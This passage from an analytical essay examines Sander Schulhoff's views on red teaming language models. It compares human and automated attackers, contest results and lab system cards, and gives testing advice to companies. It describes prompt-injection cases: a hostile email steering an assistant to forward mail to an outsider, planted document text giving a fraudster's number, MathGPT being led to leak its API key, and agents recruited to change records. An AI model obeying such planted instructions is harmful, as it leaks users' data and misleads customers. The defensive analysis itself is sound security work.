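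To find out why, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack diverted the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a short list of underlying strategies. They scored how well the list accounted for attacks from another source. For both programs, the score soon stopped rising even as successful attacks increased, because the programs were mostly rewording attacks they had already found.

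The measurements of repetition are more convincing than the retraining results. Retraining on PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in three of four set-ups, but each test had only 40 tasks. The largest gap was 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and in the other three set-ups the retrained copies differed by only one or two tasks. Zorz notes that the researchers had also chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked.

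Human collections have the same problem. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with one changed character counted as new. When they looked for near-copies among the successful attacks, they found a group of 63, all from one person, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Many of the successful attacks in a contest with hundreds of entrants may come from a few people reusing a few effective ideas.

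Repetition has long been a particular weakness of automated attackers. Before GPT-Red, OpenAI wrote that these attackers often reuse known strategies or produce new ones that do not work. Wallace and colleagues saw their attacker settle on a narrow class of attacks when it trained against one defender, which they corrected by adding defenders with different weaknesses. None of these studies measured human and automated collections of attacks on the same scale, so they do not show which is more varied.

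### Schulhoff's work on automated attacks

Schulhoff has helped improve automated attackers. He co-wrote *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in July, three months before the study that compared human attackers with an automated one. The paper presents automated red teaming as a way to find weaknesses faster and proposes a better way to measure its results.

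Models often respond differently to the same prompt, so trying an attack once doesn't reliably show how well it works. Suppose one program writes attacks that each work 10% of the time, and another writes nine useless attacks for every one that always works. If a tester tries each attack once, both programs score about 10%. Freenor and colleagues instead had a model write 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times, for 19,200 trials. Most attacks almost never worked, but some succeeded often.

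They used these rates to improve the attacker. They picked pairs of similar attacks with very different success rates, then used a model to identify what the better ones had in common and turn this into extra instructions for the attacker. The attacker's average success rate then rose, though it rose less when they chose the pairs from single trials. No people took part in the experiments. GPT-4o, by then an older model, served as the attacker, the target and the judge, so the results may not carry over to other systems.

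Repeated trials would also make contest results easier to interpret. Gray Swan judged each attack once, and many successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same models.

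## What labs and companies should test before release

Schulhoff gives different advice to frontier labs, which train the most capable models, and to companies that build products on those models. A retailer that rents a model can't retrain it after a bad test result, as a lab can, so he wants the retailer to test the parts it controls, which are the data the model can read and the actions it can take.

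### Advice to frontier labs

Schulhoff hopes the labs will stop reporting results from fixed attack sets and report only those from adaptive attacks. In *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*, he also asks for more testing by people, and says that Anthropic and OpenAI already do some. His example is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, guardrails meant to stop Claude models from giving out information on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that they have made such information much harder to extract but estimates, without giving data, that people can still extract it in under an hour.

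Nasr and colleagues add that labs should tell human testers about every defence in the system, which their own contest did not do. If a detector screens incoming mail before an agent reads it, a tester who doesn't know about the detector sees only that the attack failed, and may spend hours rewording a message that never reached the agent. Knowing about the detector lets the tester work out which part of the system stopped the attack and concentrate on that. The search attacker did better against MELON once it had full details of the defence, which suggests how much this knowledge can help. Security researchers usually assume that attackers know how a system works, so that a good result reflects the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's ignorance.

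The version of the model tested also affects what testers find. In 2024, OpenAI explained that testing an early model without its safeguards can reveal new dangers but may not reveal gaps in the safeguards. Labs that do not want to publish details of their defences can test in private. Kahn reports that Gray Swan runs closed contests for frontier labs, whose vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements.

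### Advice to companies

Schulhoff tells companies to assume that a user can make the model reveal any data it can reach and take any action it can take, in any order. He thinks this hardly matters for a chatbot that only answers questions, because a user who got it to say something offensive could get the same from ChatGPT. He would add no defence, but he would check that the chatbot can only answer questions and sees only data that its user is entitled to see.

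Schulhoff says much the same about chatbots that look up answers in a company's documents. That conclusion is hasty if outsiders can add to the documents, because planted text could make the chatbot give customers a fraudster's phone number. He also claims, again without data, that attacks of this kind are no concern in 99% of company deployments. That share will fall as companies give models more to do.

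Schulhoff cares more about the software around a model than about the model itself, and MathGPT, a website that solved maths problems, shows why. The site asked GPT-3 to write code for each problem and ran the code on its own server. Someone got the model to write code that extracted the site's secret key for OpenAI's service. Testing the model alone would have shown that it could write harmful code, but would have missed the flaw, which was that the site ran the code next to its secrets. Schulhoff says that running the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, leaves the problem "completely solved". That is true only if the sandbox contains no secrets and the code inside cannot reach the company's other systems, so a company should test both conditions.

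Testing one agent at a time may not be enough. On the podcast, Rachitsky described how a researcher used a seemingly harmless agent in ServiceNow's business software to recruit more powerful agents that could change database records and send emails. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on at the time. Testers therefore have to find out what each agent can get other agents to do.

### The email assistant

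Schulhoff's main example is an assistant that reads a user's email and forwards anything operational, such as a bill, to the head of operations. One message comes from an attacker and tells the assistant to send mail to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, the company leaks data. It may also do the forwarding that the user asked for, so that nothing looks wrong. How much damage the message can do depends on the assistant's permissions:

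| What the assistant may do | What the hostile message can achieve |
|---|---|
| Send email but not read the inbox | Nothing, because the assistant never sees the message |
| Read email but not send it | A misleading summary, but no leak by email |
| Read email and send it to anyone | A leak of anything in the inbox |
| Read email and send it only to the head of operations | No leak to outsiders by email, but the head of operations may receive the wrong messages |
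| Read email and send it once the user approves | A leak only if the user approves it by mistake |

Schulhoff has doubts about the last two arrangements. Many engineering teams lack the time or skill to limit the recipients, and nobody can always predict which permissions a task will need. He thinks user approval is good for security but expects people to want agents that finish a job without asking.

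A company can test most of these limits without inventing a clever attack. The tester assumes the model will obey the hostile message and makes the assistant's software attempt the forbidden action directly. While the assistant is writing a summary, for example, every attempt to send an email should fail. The result does not depend on how persuasive an attack is, and the company can repeat the test after every change.

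Schulhoff recommends CaMeL, a defence from Google, to set such limits automatically. As he described it, CaMeL looks at the user's request before the agent opens any email and grants only the permissions the request needs. If the user asks for a summary, the agent gets permission only to read, so a hostile email cannot make it send anything. He added that CaMeL fails when a task needs both reading and sending.

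On 10 February 2026, Schulhoff added a note to his essay saying that he had mischaracterised the original version of CaMeL and that the attack he described does not work against it. The old explanation remains below the note, and the podcast contains the same mistake. The correction matters because he had told companies that CaMeL could not protect tasks such as forwarding email. His other reservation, that CaMeL is complicated and may require a company to redesign its system, still applies.

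### Why automated red teaming "works too well"

On the podcast, Schulhoff complains that automated red teaming "works too well" because it always finds a way to make a model misbehave. He describes a vendor that runs its tool on a company's models, shows the alarmed head of security the hate speech the models produced, and sells the company a guardrail. The company learns only that its models have the same weakness as everyone else's. Yet he also says that people are better attackers than programs.

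These views are compatible, because finding some failure in a model is much easier than achieving a chosen goal against a chosen defence. If a tool tries 100 harmful goals and has an independent 5% chance of achieving each, it has a 99% chance of achieving at least one (1 − 0.95^100) but only a 5% chance of achieving any particular one. Attackers in the 2025 study had the harder task, and the crowd succeeded in every scenario while the program did not.

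Both of Schulhoff's claims are too strong as general rules. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. Automated attackers have also since found attacks that a lab's human testers missed.

A company deciding whether to release a product needs to know whether an attack takes a stranger five minutes or an expert a week. A vendor's list of failures doesn't show this, and neither does a contest's 100% success rate. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether a defence worked, not how hard it was to break, and they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. In Gray Swan's first public contest, in 2024, contestants often broke models from Chinese labs within minutes, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to break, though usually no more than about a day. A simple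 count of broken models would have hidden this difference. Testers could instead report the number of queries, the hours of skilled work or the cost before the first successful attack.

### What automated tools are worth to a company

Schulhoff writes that automated red teaming tools give a company no value "unless used in specific ways", which he does not spell out. One such use is regression testing whenever a company changes its instructions to the model, adds a tool or moves to a new model version. OpenAI has described a similar practice of turning the findings of human red teaming campaigns into automated tests for later models. Schulhoff also says that many free tools are better than the ones on sale, which is a reason to choose a free tool rather than to avoid automated testing.

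Automated tests can also compare configurations. Anthropic published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in its system card, the report a lab issues on a new model's abilities and risks. When the agent operated a graphical interface and used extended thinking (extra reasoning before it acts), a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attack had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company could learn from such figures that a restricted coding environment is much safer than control of a screen, and that the safeguards help but leave most of the risk.

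The figures also show why a tester should report more than a single average. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 attempts. Since the attacks still failed after 200 attempts in about a fifth of the cases, some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others. A company with its own tools and data would have to run its own tests to learn which of its scenarios are weak.

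### Costs, guardrails and commercial interests

Human testing is expensive, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge, and testers vary in skill. It is also slow compared with the pace of releases. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. A three-week contest like Gray Swan's in 2025 would take up more than half the time between two of these releases, even before anyone analysed the results. A lab also cannot repeat a contest exactly, because some contestants will leave and others will have learned from the last one. OpenAI has also noted that as models become more capable, people need more expertise to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

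Schulhoff dismisses guardrails more strongly than his evidence supports. Even his co-authors see some use for them against unsophisticated attacks. He replies that guardrails do not deter attackers, citing contests in which people kept trying until they got through. But contestants have prizes to win, so their persistence is weak evidence of how a bored customer trying to embarrass a shop's chatbot would behave. On the podcast, he says that such a person might find a guardrail too much work and go to ChatGPT instead, which would be a success for the shop. His warning about overconfidence is better founded, because a company that believes its guardrail stops everything may give an agent permissions it should not have.

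Schulhoff profits from some of what he recommends. HackAPrompt sells engagements, courses, workshops and security advice, and people who take a course can sit an exam for a certificate. When he urges companies to retrain their security staff, he refers them to his own course, which is also linked from the official page for the Lenny's Podcast episode *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*. The vendors he criticises have a similar financial interest in automated tools and guardrails. But some of his advice runs against his interests. He tells most companies that they have little to fear, and he discourages researchers from looking for new attacks, although his contests depend on people who enjoy doing so.

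### What the labs publish

OpenAI has not followed Schulhoff's advice completely, but its recent tests rely heavily on adaptive attacks. The GPT-6 Astra card has separate sections for fixed and multi-turn jailbreak tests, while the October card for GPT-6 Sol and Luna has a heading only for the multi-turn tests. 鲍 writes in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that the multi-turn tests include adaptive attacks, and that both models resisted better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget tested. Results for several budgets come closer to measuring an attacker's effort than a single success rate does.

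For prompt injection, OpenAI uses GPT-Red. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% and Luna 99.79% on tests of whether a model keeps to the instructions with the most authority. Attacks hidden in outside material worked more often. The August figures below come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), and the October ones are 100% minus the scores that 鲍 gives:

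| Model | Date of results, 2026 | Success rate of indirect prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | August | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | August | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | October | 4.20% |

Sol's rate fell between August and October and Luna's rose, but the rates are comparable only if the tests were the same. If OpenAI had strengthened GPT-Red in the meantime, for example, Luna's higher rate might reflect a better attacker rather than a weaker model. Labs that rely entirely on adaptive attacks face this problem, and they can reduce it by also running an unchanged older attacker or a fixed set of attacks. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so they may do worse against other attackers.

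OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests that came partly from human red teaming, and reports that it answered them more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. Reusing old requests checks the new model against attacks people have already found, but nobody adapts those attacks to the new model.

Anthropic also combines fixed and adaptive tests. In an earlier system card, it paired a Gray Swan benchmark with adaptive attacks on agents in coding and other settings. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. Digital Applied (2026) cites the same card as reporting a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks in coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, every attempt failed in more than 99% of scenarios. If it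 is the rate per attempt, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's November card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, again has a section on prompt injection in agents.

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI use Gray Swan to help test their models before release. Gray Swan relaunched its public platform, Arena, on 20 October 2026 with a contest in which people attacked agents through indirect prompt injection. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November. Gray Swan had asked vendors to switch off their guardrails for its 2025 contest, but the public Arena now uses models with guardrails. The new results will therefore better reflect the products people use, but they won't be directly comparable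 with the old ones.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the labs have made their models substantially more robust since 2024, and that fewer people are able and willing to attack them. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because the attacker may have to build a web page or plant a forum post for it to find. To train more testers, Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and certificates, and it can invite the best performers to work on tests for its clients.
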